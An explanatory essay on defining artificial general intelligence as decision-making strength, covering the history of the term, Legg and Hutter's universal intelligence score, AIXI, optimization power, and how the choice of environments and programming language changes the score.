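# Defining artificial general intelligence by decision-making strength, and how general intelligence is measured in AI systems

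## What is meant by general intelligence and by decision-making strength?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that is competent across a broad range of tasks and situations. People disagree about how broad the range must be and how well the system must do within it. Stanford HAI's *What is AGI (Artificial General Intelligence)?* sets the level at human or beyond, but adds that people mean different things by "human-level" and that no universally accepted test exists. Under one family of definitions, a system is generally intelligent to the degree that it chooses well across many different situations, whichever tasks it performs.

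### Narrow and general systems

The opposite of AGI is narrow AI. The standard example is a chess engine, which searches through possible moves and replies for the move that leads to the best position it can find. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, this way in 1997. The AI theorists Legg and Hutter point out in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) that if the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until engineers reworked it. Ben Goertzel's *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) turns this into a rough criterion, by which a system is narrow if a small change in its context or instructions typically forces people to reprogram it.

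Early researchers assumed that a machine would need general abilities to play chess well, because humans use such abilities when they play. According to *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019), they found shortcuts instead, and the programs they built carried over only to similar board games. The field found this somewhat disappointing.

Developers make a language model agent by training a language model to predict the next word in a text, then connecting it to tools such as a web browser so that it can act as well as answer. A user can ask the same agent to plan a journey, find the fault in a program, and summarize a contract without an engineer having to change anything. The agent can also read a modified set of chess rules and try to play by them, though it may still lose badly to a chess engine at the ordinary game.

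Performance is how well a system does on a given task, and generality is how wide a range of tasks it handles at a given level of performance. George Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, illustrates the difference with pocket calculators, which are superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models, which were general though barely articulate.

Google DeepMind built both dimensions into its 2023 "Levels of AGI" scheme. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, describe its grades of performance: "competent" means the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "expert" the 90th, "virtuoso" the 99th, and "superhuman" better than everyone. AlphaGo, the company's Go-playing program, counts as a virtuoso narrow AI. But the scheme has only two values for generality, narrow and general. According to the survey *Defining AI Agents*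 (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected to this and proposed five levels instead, based on the number and diversity of tasks an agent has mastered. The objection seems right, because no real system is good at everything, so none would count as general if generality were all-or-nothing.

### The parts of a decision

A small example can introduce the terms used to describe choices. A traveller has thirty minutes to reach the station. Walking always takes twenty-five minutes. The bus takes ten minutes if the road is clear, which leaves time for breakfast, and forty-five if it is jammed. The traveller could also take the next bus, which comes five minutes later. The traveller cannot tell from the front door whether the road is clear.

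The traveller is the agent, a term for anything that receives observations and chooses actions. The environment is the situation the agent acts in, including how that situation responds to actions and what counts as success. Here it includes the road, the buses and the train timetable. The goal is to catch the train in reasonable comfort, and the numbers below are the values assigned to each outcome.

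| | Road clear | Road jammed |
|---|---|---|
| Walk | 6 | 6 |
| Take this bus | 10 | 0 |
| Take the next bus | 8 | 0 |

This is the standard layout of decision theory, which the economists Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, recommend for thinking about intelligence. It has a set of available actions, a set of possible states of the world (the agent does not know which one is true), and a function that assigns a value to every pairing of action and state. The agent first rules out dominated actions, which are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. It rules out the next bus because this bus is at least as good in both columns.

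The remaining step is harder because neither option is always best. The bus is better on a clear road, and walking is better on a jammed one. If the traveller knows that the chance of a jam is *p*, the bus is worth 10 × (1 − *p*) on average, which is more than the 6 for walking whenever *p* is below 0.4. If the traveller has no idea of the chance, they need some other principle for choosing, called a decision rule. A cautious person might look only at the worst case and walk. Another might look at regret, the gap between what a choice yields and what the best choice would have yielded. Walking on a clear morning, for example, has a regret of 4. Dominitz and Manski hold that no decision rule is optimal in general, only more or less reasonable.

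Now suppose the traveller makes the same trip every day. Rain tends to jam the road, so after a few weeks the traveller settles into the habit of walking when it rains and taking the bus otherwise. This habit is a policy, the rule an agent uses to choose its next action based on what it has observed.

A human traveller knows what the trip is for, but someone has to convey the goal to a machine or a dog. Legg and Hutter argue that building the goal in would limit the agent to that goal, and that explaining it in words would require the agent to understand language. They therefore give the agent a reward, a signal of how good its current situation is, much as a trainer gives a dog treats. The agent always tries to collect reward, but what earns it can differ between environments, so the same framework covers winning a game, solving a puzzle and getting to the station.

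A good choice can still turn out badly. Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" The player keeps the note after a "yes" and loses it after a "no". By the thirteenth note, any sensible player is answering "yes" every time. The player does not know that answering "yes" to the thirteenth means being shot. Someone not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might say "no" and live, but only by luck. An action should be judged by how likely it was to succeed given what the agent could know, and a fair assessment needs enough different situations for luck to average out.

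### Where the term AGI came from

The first known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper about arms races. The paper applies the term to systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that can learn and use general knowledge, and that could replace human intelligence at almost any point in "industrial or military operations". Gubrud does not require these systems to be conscious, and his examples of what they could do include running a mine, flying an airplane and planning a battle.

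Few people noticed Gubrud's paper. Some years later, Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on powerful, broadly capable AI. Their working title, "Real AI", was too controversial, and Shane Legg, who didn't know of Gubrud's paper, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-authored, dates this to 2001, while Goertzel remembers "2002 or so" in *Who coined the term "AGI"?*. "Strong AI" was the obvious alternative, but it implied that a program like Deep Blue was weak, and philosophers already used it for the thesis that a machine that behaves as if it has a mind really has one. The new term also pleasantly echoed *g*, the general factor that psychologists infer because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others.

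By the book's definition, an AGI solves complex problems in a variety of contexts and learns to solve problems it did not know about when it was created. It must also have a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control, which most later definitions no longer require.

Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* (2025) describes how the meaning then changed. At first, AGI meant a machine that could do any task a human could, including making coffee or fixing a car. When robotics fell behind the rest of computing, most of the field narrowed this to tasks a human could do at a computer, and more recently to most of the "economically valuable" ones. (The article also dates the term to the mid-20th century, which is too early. The founders of AI had the ambition in the 1950s, but the term came later.) This account is a little too neat,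 since Gubrud was already writing about machines that replace human labor. Burnell and colleagues omit the words "industrial or military" when they quote Gubrud's definition, which removes much of its economic emphasis.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that many people who talk about AGI now mean superhuman intelligence, or even consciousness. OpenAI suggested in September 2026 that AGI had arrived or was imminent, but whether that was true depended heavily on which meaning of AGI one used.

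### Defining AGI and detecting it

A definition of AGI states what it is, while a measure is a way to tell whether, or how far, a system has it. Legg and Hutter conclude that one should define intelligence as cleanly as possible and accept that every test of it will be imperfect. They compare it to randomness, which statisticians check by running a battery of tests for regularities on a sequence of numbers. If passing the battery were the definition of randomness, a sequence constructed with an obvious pattern would count as random as long as it passed. The same objection applies to the psychologist Edwin Boring's 1923 proposal that intelligence is simply whatever intelligence tests measure. This is a practical problem for AI because developers can tune a system to a known test.

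Distinguishing the two still leaves open which definition to adopt. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, draws on the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who thought it made little sense to call the definition of an inexact everyday concept right or wrong. In his view, a definition is more or less satisfactory depending on whether it is close enough to ordinary usage, exact, simple, and fruitful for science. For instance, zoologists replaced an everyday notion of fish that included whales with a narrower one that supported better generalizations.

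The choice of definition can change whether a system counts as AGI. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Of the five families of definition considered, the claim held under the one based on task performance and failed under three others. It could not be judged under the economic definition because data were lacking on whether AI was replacing workers. A single author did all the scoring, so the result is more an illustration than a finding. Still, the underlying point that these definitions measure different quantities is sound.

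### A working meaning for decision-making strength

"Decision-making strength" has no standard definition. A serviceable one is how well an agent's choices achieve given goals, over a stated set of environments.

The idea of intelligence as decision-making strength is much older than the phrase. In the mid-20th century, the psychologist David Wechsler, whose intelligence tests are still widely used, defined intelligence as the capacity "to act purposefully, to think rationally and to deal effectively with" one's environment. Dominitz and Manski place this among the many definitions that relate intelligence to performance in decision making. The idea also comes from the rational agent of AI textbooks. In *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) reproduce a textbook version by David Poole and colleagues, in which an intelligent agent does what is appropriate for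 its circumstances and its goal, adapts when either changes, learns from experience, and chooses well within the limits of its perception and computing power. After gathering some seventy definitions, Legg and Hutter condensed them into their own, "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", which they also expressed as a formula. *What is Intelligence?* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls this "optimization power", a near-synonym of decision-making strength.

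Not every definition in the collection fits. Marvin Minsky's "the ability to solve hard problems" does not require breadth, and Lewis Terman's "ability to carry on abstract thinking" describes a mental process without mentioning goals.

Decision-making strength is measured over a stated set of environments, and the choice of set can greatly change how two players compare. In another of Legg and Hutter's games, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and wins a dollar for each correct guess. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time, so a player who always guesses "one" earns 50 cents a round on average, and no policy does better. If the coins instead land heads nine times in ten, two heads come up 81 percent of the time and one head only 18 percent. The player who always guesses "one" then averages 18 cents a round, while a player who keeps count of the results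 soon switches to "two" and averages 81 cents. The two players are about equally strong when judged on fair coins alone, but the one who counts is much stronger when judged on both kinds.

A chess engine has very high decision-making strength over a set of environments that contains only chess. This is a theory of *general* intelligence because it requires the set to be wide. Even with a wide set, a single average can hide how general a system is. A system that scores 100 percent in half of its environments and zero in the rest has the same average as one that scores 50 percent in all of them.

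The working meaning takes the agent's goals as given, so a strong decision-maker may have bad goals. It also leaves out what goes on inside the agent and how much computation the agent uses. The Poole textbook definition mentions finite computation, whereas Legg and Hutter leave such limits out of theirs. They argue that if a rat had human-level learning and problem-solving abilities, nobody would call it more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller.

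Defining general intelligence by decision-making strength has three main rivals. Chollet defines intelligence as efficient learning, meaning how little experience a system needs to become good at something new. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) require an AGI to be as versatile and proficient as a well-educated adult. The third definition is based on economic usefulness, and counts a system as AGI if it can do most economically valuable work. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists this among the common definitions in forecasting and industry.

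## How can the quality of decisions across all environments be put into one number?

Legg and Hutter do it by imagining the agent in every environment that a computer could simulate, measuring how well it does in each, and adding up the results with more weight on the simpler ones. In symbols, the universal intelligence score of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

In the formula, μ is an environment, V(π, μ) is how well the agent π does in that environment, K(μ) is how complicated the environment is, and Σ is a sum over all the environments. Most of the work in constructing the formula is deciding how to define these terms.

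### Scoring one environment

The agent and the environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. The history is the record of everything so far. After any given history, the agent's policy π gives the probability of each possible next action, and the environment μ gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward. This description doesn't specify how the agent works inside, so π could describe a program or a person pressing keys. The goal has no separate symbol because it is contained in the rewards, so a maze with cheese in the left corner is a different environment from the same maze with cheese in the right corner.

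When rewards are added up over time, which of two agents is better can depend on how much the distant future counts. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per round with one that explores for 80 rounds, earning 0.2 on average, and then earns 1.0 per round. After 100 rounds the first agent has about 90 and the explorer has 36. The explorer catches up at around round 640 and stays ahead from then on.

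The usual remedy is discounting, which shrinks a reward by a constant factor γ for every round of delay. If γ is 0.95, a reward of 0.7 is worth about 0.42 ten rounds away and about 0.004 a hundred rounds away, so an agent has little reason to plan more than about twenty rounds ahead. But for any horizon, some task needs a longer one. Five moves are enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess. Legg and Hutter also wanted a single definition of intelligence, and discounting would give them a different one for every value of γ.

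Legg and Hutter instead require that the total reward from an environment never exceed 1. V(π, μ) is then the total reward the agent can expect, a number between 0 and 1. Without a limit like this, two agents that kept earning forever could both have infinite totals, which couldn't be compared. In one of their example environments, the agent can go up or down, and in round *k* it earns 2^(−*k*) if it does the opposite of what it did in the round before. The available rewards halve each time, so they never add up to more than 1. How much speed matters now depends on the environment. It matters a lot in this one, because an agent that takes ten rounds to spot the pattern has less than 0.001 left to earn.

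The cap on total reward looks artificial if the environment is the real world, which sets no such limit. Legg and Hutter concede that a more accurate framework would have a separate goal system, which interprets the state of the world and issues rewards accordingly. When someone touches something hot, for example, the pain arises in the person. Legg and Hutter make the goal system part of the environment to keep the formula simple, which seems harmless as long as the aim is to define a score.

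### Weighting the environments

The sum runs over all computable environments, meaning those whose probabilities a program can calculate. These environments can involve chance. For example, a very short program can specify that heads and tails are equally likely, even though no program can predict the tosses of a fair coin. Legg and Hutter exclude uncomputable environments because nobody could use a computer to test an agent in them, and because most would have hardly any structure to learn. They know of no evidence that the physical universe is uncomputable.

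There are infinitely many computable environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter base the weights on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. For example, almost everyone continues the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6 and 8, but it gives 58 next, which would be marked wrong on any intelligence test. If simple environments carry more weight, an agent that favors simple explanations will do well on average. Dominitz and Manski welcome the idea of relating intelligence to decisions in a wide range of environments but reject this appeal to Occam's razor.

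The measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, *K*, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given thing. A string of a trillion zeros is long but has low complexity, because a short loop can print it. A trillion random digits almost certainly have no description much shorter than the digits themselves. For an environment, *K* is roughly the length of the shortest program that specifies it. (The length depends somewhat on the programming language, which can affect how agents rank.)

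The weight 2^(−K) halves with every extra bit in the environment's shortest program. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) interprets a closely related distribution as the output of a universal computer that runs a random program. If someone writes a program by tossing a coin for each bit, the chance of producing a particular two-bit program is 1 in 4, and the chance of producing a particular ten-bit program is 1 in 1,024. An environment's weight is the chance of producing its shortest program this way. The weights add up to no more than 1, so Υ also lies between 0 and 1.

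A complex environment is not necessarily a difficult one. Legg and Hutter imagine an intricate environment that gives the agent the maximum reward whatever it does. Describing this environment takes a long program, but even an agent that does nothing succeeds in it. The weights depend on an environment's complexity, not on its difficulty, because Occam's razor applies to hypotheses about how the world works.

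Legg and Hutter check the formula against some very simple agents. One that acts at random scores low because it doesn't exploit even simple patterns. One that keeps a table of which actions earned rewards after which observations does better. This agent still fails in the up-and-down game, where the right move depends on its own previous move, but a version whose table reaches one round further back succeeds. Both table-based agents fail in an environment modelled on a playground slide because they don't look far enough ahead. Resting at the bottom gives a small reward each round. Climbing gives none, but sliding down in the next round gives sixteen times the reward for resting, so an agent that plans two rounds ahead climbs. Each of these improvements generally raises the score. Deep Blue ranks below even the simplest table-based agent because it would miss trivial patterns everywhere outside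 chess.

### An example with three environments

Suppose there were only three environments, whose shortest descriptions are 2, 3 and 5 bits long. A specialist agent makes perfect decisions in the simplest one and poor decisions in the other two, while a generalist makes fairly good decisions in all three.

| Environment | Description length | Weight | Specialist's result | Generalist's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
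| A | 2 bits | 1/4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| B | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| C | 5 bits | 1/32 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Weighted total | | | 0.275 | about 0.244 |

The specialist scores higher overall, even though it achieves nothing in C and little in B. Environment A carries more than 60 percent of the total weight, so the specialist's 0.4 lead there gains it 0.1 points on the generalist. It loses 0.05 points to the generalist in B and about 0.019 in C. With equal weights, the generalist would win by 0.6 to 0.4.

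A specialist can score quite high under this formula if its environment is simple, but it scores low if the environment is complicated. If the results of the specialist in the example were reversed, with 1.0 in C and 0 in A, its total would be only about 0.056. Deep Blue is in this position because the rules of chess take a fairly long program to describe.

The example exaggerates the problem, because the real sum has infinitely many terms. An environment whose shortest description is 100 bits long changes the score by less than 10^(−30), however well the agent does in it. An agent can therefore gain much from complex environments only through abilities that help in a vast number of them, and such abilities deserve to be called general. Legg and Hutter add that an agent with a very high score must do well in most simple environments and reasonably well in many complex ones. They are right,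 but a middling score, like any average, may not show how uneven the agent's performance is.

So "general" in this definition describes the set of environments. If it is meant to describe an agent that is evenly competent across them, the definition needs a second number, such as the agent's worst result (0 for the specialist and 0.6 for the generalist) or the share of environments in which it reaches some minimum result.

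### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

Hutter described AIXI, the agent that maximizes this score, before the score existed. AIXI starts by assuming it could be in any computable environment and gives each one the prior probability 2^(−K), up to a constant. It updates these probabilities as observations come in. Before each action, it considers every possible future and chooses the action with the highest expected total reward.

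Suppose an agent faces two buttons and considers only two hypotheses. Under the first, which takes 2 bits to describe, the left button gives a reward. Under the second, which takes 3 bits, the right button does. The hypotheses get weights of 1/4 and 1/8, so the agent initially treats the left button as twice as likely to give the reward. Then a lamp comes on, which happens 20 percent of the time under the first hypothesis and 80 percent of the time under the second. The odds change from 2 to 1 in favor of the left button to 2 to 1 in favor of the right, so the agent presses the right button. AIXI does the same with infinitely many hypotheses and long sequences of actions.

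This also settles how much to explore, which designers of practical learning systems usually have to handle separately. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) explains that AIXI tries something unfamiliar when what it might learn is likely to bring more reward later. It stops exploring once it is certain enough about its environment.

AIXI has the highest average performance over all environments, given the weights, but it does not get the best possible result in every one. If the right button always gives the reward, an agent that always presses it will do better than AIXI, which may begin with the left. No agent could be perfect everywhere, because pressing the left button first might permanently end all rewards in one environment, while pressing the right might do so in another, and an agent starts with no way to tell which environment it is in. Legg and Hutter also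 cite a proof that AIXI's performance converges to the optimum in any environment where a general agent can achieve this.

In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, his exposition of the theory, Hutter says there are strong arguments that AIXI is "the most intelligent unbiased agent possible". AIXI's place at the top of the scale should not count as one of these arguments, because Legg and Hutter derived their score from an earlier ranking of agents that Hutter had constructed to reflect the equations for AIXI, which guaranteed that AIXI would come first. The convergence results are better evidence because they concern how AIXI would perform on familiar kinds of problems, such as prediction and classification.

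*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends AIXI to a wider class of goals than collecting reward by assigning a value to each possible history. This raises a problem because some of AIXI's hypotheses predict only the beginning of a history, which leaves some probability unaccounted for. The missing probability can be interpreted as the chance that the agent dies. Wyeth and Hutter argue that it is just as natural to interpret it as total ignorance about what comes next, and they work out the agent's expected values under that interpretation.

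### Why nobody can compute the score or build AIXI

To find *K* for an environment, one would have to check whether any program shorter than the shortest one known also describes it. Some of these programs will still be running after a year, and they might yet stop with the right output. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell whether a program will eventually stop. A search can therefore keep finding shorter descriptions, but in general it cannot establish that it has found the shortest. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) notes that AIXI cannot be computed for the same reason.

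Knowing *K* would not make AIXI practical either. With four possible actions and ten possible perceptions in each round, the next ten rounds could go in about ten quadrillion ways, and AIXI would have to weigh them all under every hypothesis. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) proves that even finding a policy within a small margin of the optimum is undecidable, which means that no program can always deliver the answer and stop. The paper does construct a near-optimal version that is computable in the limit. A program can keep revising its choice of action and will eventually settle on a good one, but it never signals that it has settled.

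Hutter has also defined a version of AIXI that limits the length and running time of the programs it considers, which makes it computable in principle but still too slow to be practical. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, describe the score itself as only asymptotically computable, so practical tests must use a finite sample of environments and a computable substitute for *K*.

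Genewein and colleagues point out that AIXI's hypotheses cover only computable environments. AIXI itself is not computable, so these hypotheses exclude any world that contains it or another AIXI agent. This is a gap in a theory of the ideal decision-maker, because real agents are part of the world they act in and often have to deal with others like themselves. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* extends the theory to such agents.

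An ideal that nobody can build may still be useful as a standard of comparison, as an ideal gas is in physics. Genewein and colleagues compare the theory to thermodynamics, which sets limits on engines but doesn't explain how to build one. They acknowledge that the theory has not been the main driver of modern AI.

### Optimization power

One can also put a number on an agent's choices by looking at the result and asking how unlikely anything that good would be by chance. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed this in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). Rank all the possible outcomes by the agent's preferences, count those that are at least as good as the one it achieved, and divide by the total number. The smaller this fraction, the smaller the target the agent has hit. Yudkowsky takes the logarithm to base 2 of the inverse, which gives optimization power in bits:

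optimization power = log₂ (all outcomes ÷ outcomes at least as good)

If there are 1,024 equally likely outcomes and the agent gets the best one, its optimization power is 10 bits, because 1,024 is 2 to the tenth power. Getting the second-best outcome gives 9 bits, and an outcome that just makes the top half gives 1 bit. Each extra bit halves the share of outcomes that are at least as good as the one the agent gets.

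The measure needs less information than Legg and Hutter's score because it uses only the order of the agent's preferences, not how much better one outcome is than another. But it describes a single result, which may be partly due to luck, so measuring an agent's skill would require many trials. An agent that picks at random among the 1,024 outcomes registers about 1.4 bits on average and has a 1 in 1,024 chance of registering 10.

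It also requires a view of what would happen without the agent, since outcomes are rarely all equally likely. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of several proposals, makes this explicit by assuming a default distribution, which describes what one expects if the agent does nothing or takes some standard action. The choice of default affects the result. For example, a ball at the bottom of a hill counts as a significant achievement if the default treats every position on the slope as equally likely, but not if it accounts for gravity.

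A reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* objected in the comments by comparing two tasks that each require an output of ten million bits. In the first, no two neighboring bits may differ, so only all ones and all zeros qualify, and success counts for 9,999,999 bits of optimization power. In the second, the output must be a music file of a pleasant song. Vastly more outputs qualify, so success counts for fewer bits, yet a beginner can program the first task in a few lines and the second is hard. Yudkowsky replied that the first task seems easy only because people see the short program at once, and that it would be the harder of the two for someone who tried outputs at random and learned only whether each had succeeded. With this reply, he fairly defends the measure as a count of how small the target is, but also concedes that it is a poor guide to how much intelligence a task requires.

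Another reader imagined a fool who happens to know the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. The fool can bring about outcomes that Einstein cannot, but nobody would call the fool more intelligent. The same is largely true of people who inherit money or power. Legg and Hutter's score is less exposed to this problem because it covers the same wide set of environments for every agent, and knowing one password adds almost nothing to the total.

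The day after the original post, Yudkowsky proposed measuring intelligence, as distinct from optimization power, in a second post summarized in *[SEQ RERUN] Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*. He suggested dividing optimization power by the resources the agent needed, or by the amount of optimization that had already gone into making it. If two agents can shape the world equally well but one needs far more resources, the other seems to be acting more intelligently. Luke Muehlhauser adopted the idea as a working definition at MIRI. "Cross-domain" adds the requirement of breadth, since a chess engine may be very efficient, but only at chess.

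Muehlhauser admits that this is imprecise. Dividing by resources requires an exchange rate between different kinds, such as time, energy, memory and data. The ratio can also be higher for a weaker agent. Suppose one agent reaches 10 bits in an hour and another reaches 20 bits in a thousand hours. The second has hit a target about a thousand times smaller, but its ratio is 500 times lower. If the target is a cure for a disease, most people would consider the second agent more capable. Legg and Hutter treat efficiency as a separate quantity, which seems better because one can then report both strength and efficiency.

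Muehlhauser also sketches a more exact definition, which fixes a standard distribution of goals and another of environments, and subtracts a penalty for resource use. The result would look much like Legg and Hutter's formula. Apart from the penalty, the main difference is that Muehlhauser would let the weights reflect human concerns. People care more about whether an AI can do science than whether it can paint abstract art, and more about what it can achieve in the solar system than inside a black hole.

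### The score as a scale from AGI to superintelligence

*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report that Legg and Hutter co-wrote nearly two decades after their original paper, discusses how AI might develop beyond human level. It uses their score as a scale with three main points. AGI is a system with roughly the intelligence of a single human, which Genewein and colleagues take to mean the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a system that outperforms large groups of human experts in virtually every domain of human interest. AIXI is the upper end of the scale, which real systems can approach but never reach.

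Genewein and colleagues suggest that an ASI should at least reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and that it should need perhaps a tenth of the time. They fix the date so that the bar doesn't move as technology improves. Otherwise the experts could meet any challenge by inventing a superintelligence and having it solve the problem.

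Because the scale is continuous, Genewein and colleagues see no need to say exactly which scores correspond to AGI and ASI, as long as there is a large gap between the two. They state that their use of the score is "not literal", and it could hardly be literal when nobody has calculated the score of a human. Legg and Hutter suspected in 2007 that a human's score might not be very high compared with that of some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain is specialized for handling information from the human senses. The reference point for AGI therefore comes from comparing systems with people on tasks that people do, and the formula contributes the idea of a single scale that extends far above human level.

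Comparing AIXI with today's AI systems takes care because AIXI is a learning procedure that starts out knowing nothing about its environment, whereas a trained language model has already learned from an enormous amount of text. Genewein and colleagues recommend comparing AIXI with the model's architecture and training method, or giving AIXI the same training data first. Even then, a specialized system might outperform AIXI on a particular benchmark, but AIXI is guaranteed to do better eventually as the set of tasks becomes broader.

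Genewein and colleagues also connect the theory to how developers train language models. A model that predicts text well has in effect found a compact description of it, and the search for short descriptions is also central to AIXI. On this view, training a very large model on very diverse data roughly approximates the ideal predictor, to which developers can then add planning. Genewein and colleagues take this as some support for the conjecture that current methods can go a long way toward general intelligence, though they note that today's models still struggle to keep learning after training and to plan robustly. Nothing in the theory rules out such progress, but the argument can't be used to estimate how much computing power or data it would take.

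Genewein and colleagues also consider the complaint that "all computable tasks" is too broad a basis for judging intelligence or comparing it with human intelligence. Most computable environments resemble nothing that anyone will encounter. The measure could instead focus on tasks of current and future human interest, either by excluding all other tasks or by giving these more weight. Exclusion would invalidate many of the mathematical guarantees about AIXI, so weighting fits the theory better. Either way, someone would have to decide which tasks are of human interest, which is the kind of judgment the original formula was meant to avoid.

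## Does the answer change with the choice of environments and decision rule?

The answer can change. In the example with three environments, the specialist won narrowly because the one environment it had mastered, A, had the shortest description. Suppose instead that A takes 5 bits to describe and C takes only 2, while both agents behave as before.

| Environment | Description length | Weight | Specialist's result | Generalist's result |
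|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 bits | 1/32 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| B | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| C | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Weighted total | | | about 0.056 | about 0.244 |

The specialist's total falls from 0.275 to about 0.056. The generalist's total stays at about 0.244 because it performs equally well in every environment and the three weights still have the same sum. The generalist now ranks first, with more than four times the specialist's score.

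### How far the programming language can distort the score

Description lengths can change like this because they depend on the programming language. Theorists fix the language by choosing a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program. By the invariance theorem, switching languages changes the Kolmogorov complexity of anything by at most a constant, roughly the length of a program that translates between the two languages.

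Legg and Hutter's formula halves an environment's weight for each extra bit of complexity, so an extra hundred bits matter enormously, though they would hardly matter when compressing a long file. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that environments with a complexity of 100 or less almost completely determine an agent's score, although nearly all environments are more complex than that. Which environments fall into this small group depends on the language used to measure complexity.

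Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how bad the effect can be. For any computable policy, such as "do nothing", they describe an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives zero reward forever after the first departure from it, an outcome they call hell. They construct a language in which this environment has a very short description, so AIXI initially assigns it a high probability. The resulting prior, which they call dogmatic, still satisfies the formal requirements because it gives every other computable environment some probability.

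AIXI can't discover its mistake while it follows the policy, because a world with the trap looks exactly like a world without it, so the evidence never changes the odds between them. In one version of the construction, AIXI continues to assign a probability of about 99 percent to the trap. Departing from the policy is then worth at most about 0.01, even if it would earn the maximum value of 1 in the other 1 percent of cases, and AIXI follows the policy as long as it expects to earn more than that by doing so. For example, if AIXI earns a reward for each bit of a sequence it predicts correctly, and the policy gets every third bit right, AIXI will be right a third of the time, while tossing a coin would be right half the time.

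Leike and Hutter draw several conclusions about the intelligence score:

- If one builds AIXI with one language and measures it with another, its score can be arbitrarily close to the lowest possible.
- For any given AIXI, some language gives it a score near 0 while other agents score near 1. The trick is to put almost all the weight on an environment that punishes AIXI's very first action forever and rewards every other first action.
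- Any computable policy, including "do nothing", comes arbitrarily close to the top score in some language.

They call the score "entirely subjective", which reverses Hutter's earlier position. In 2007, he and Legg wrote that universal intelligence does not depend on any subjective criteria, though they conceded that a change of language could change how agents compare.

The result also weakens the case for AIXI as an ideal. The convergence proof does not cover the class of all computable environments, because no agent converges to the optimum in all of them. Extra exploration can make an agent's long-run success independent of the language in a weak sense, but the agent then has to try actions that it predicts are very likely to be damaging or dangerous.

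The score is still meaningful, because once someone fixes the language, every agent has a definite score and AIXI has the highest. The choice of language also matters much less for prediction alone than for action. A predictor sees the next bit whatever it guessed, so a change of language can add only a limited number of errors, whereas an agent never sees what would have followed from the actions it didn't take. The theorems show that bad languages exist but don't show that ordinary ones are bad, and Leike and Hutter call the languages in their proofs unnatural.

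Nobody has a good definition of a natural language. One could require short translations to and from some standard language, but one would still have to choose the standard. This requirement might not even exclude the dogmatic prior. In the 99 percent example, translating in one direction takes at most 7 bits. The length in the other direction depends mainly on how complicated the policy is, and "do nothing" is a simple policy, so that translation may also be short. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) still describes intrinsically desirable properties of a language as "elusive".

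The practical evidence is more reassuring, but limited. Legg and Veness built a test by sampling random programs in a very simple language, and the agents they expected to be more intelligent scored higher. Small changes to the language made no qualitative difference. They were encouraged that the first language they tried gave these results, but acknowledged that it was the only one they tried and so a single data point. Tests based on different sensible languages may well rank agents the same way when the agents differ greatly in ability. When two agents are close, as in the example with three environments, a score means little unless the language is reported with it.

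### Giving every problem the same weight

A finite number of environments can be weighted equally to avoid favoring any of them, but the resulting measure may give every agent the same score. Suppose a predictor sees the first two bits of a three-bit sequence and has to guess the third. For each pair of opening bits, one sequence continues with 0 and another with 1. Every predictor therefore gets exactly four of the eight possible sequences right, including one that looks for a pattern and then guesses the opposite.

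This is a small-scale version of the "no free lunch" theorems. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, gives the example of a program that searches for the lowest point of a landscape by moving downhill. Its average performance over all possible landscapes is no better than that of a program that moves uphill. Equal weights give good judgment no advantage here, even though they look neutral.

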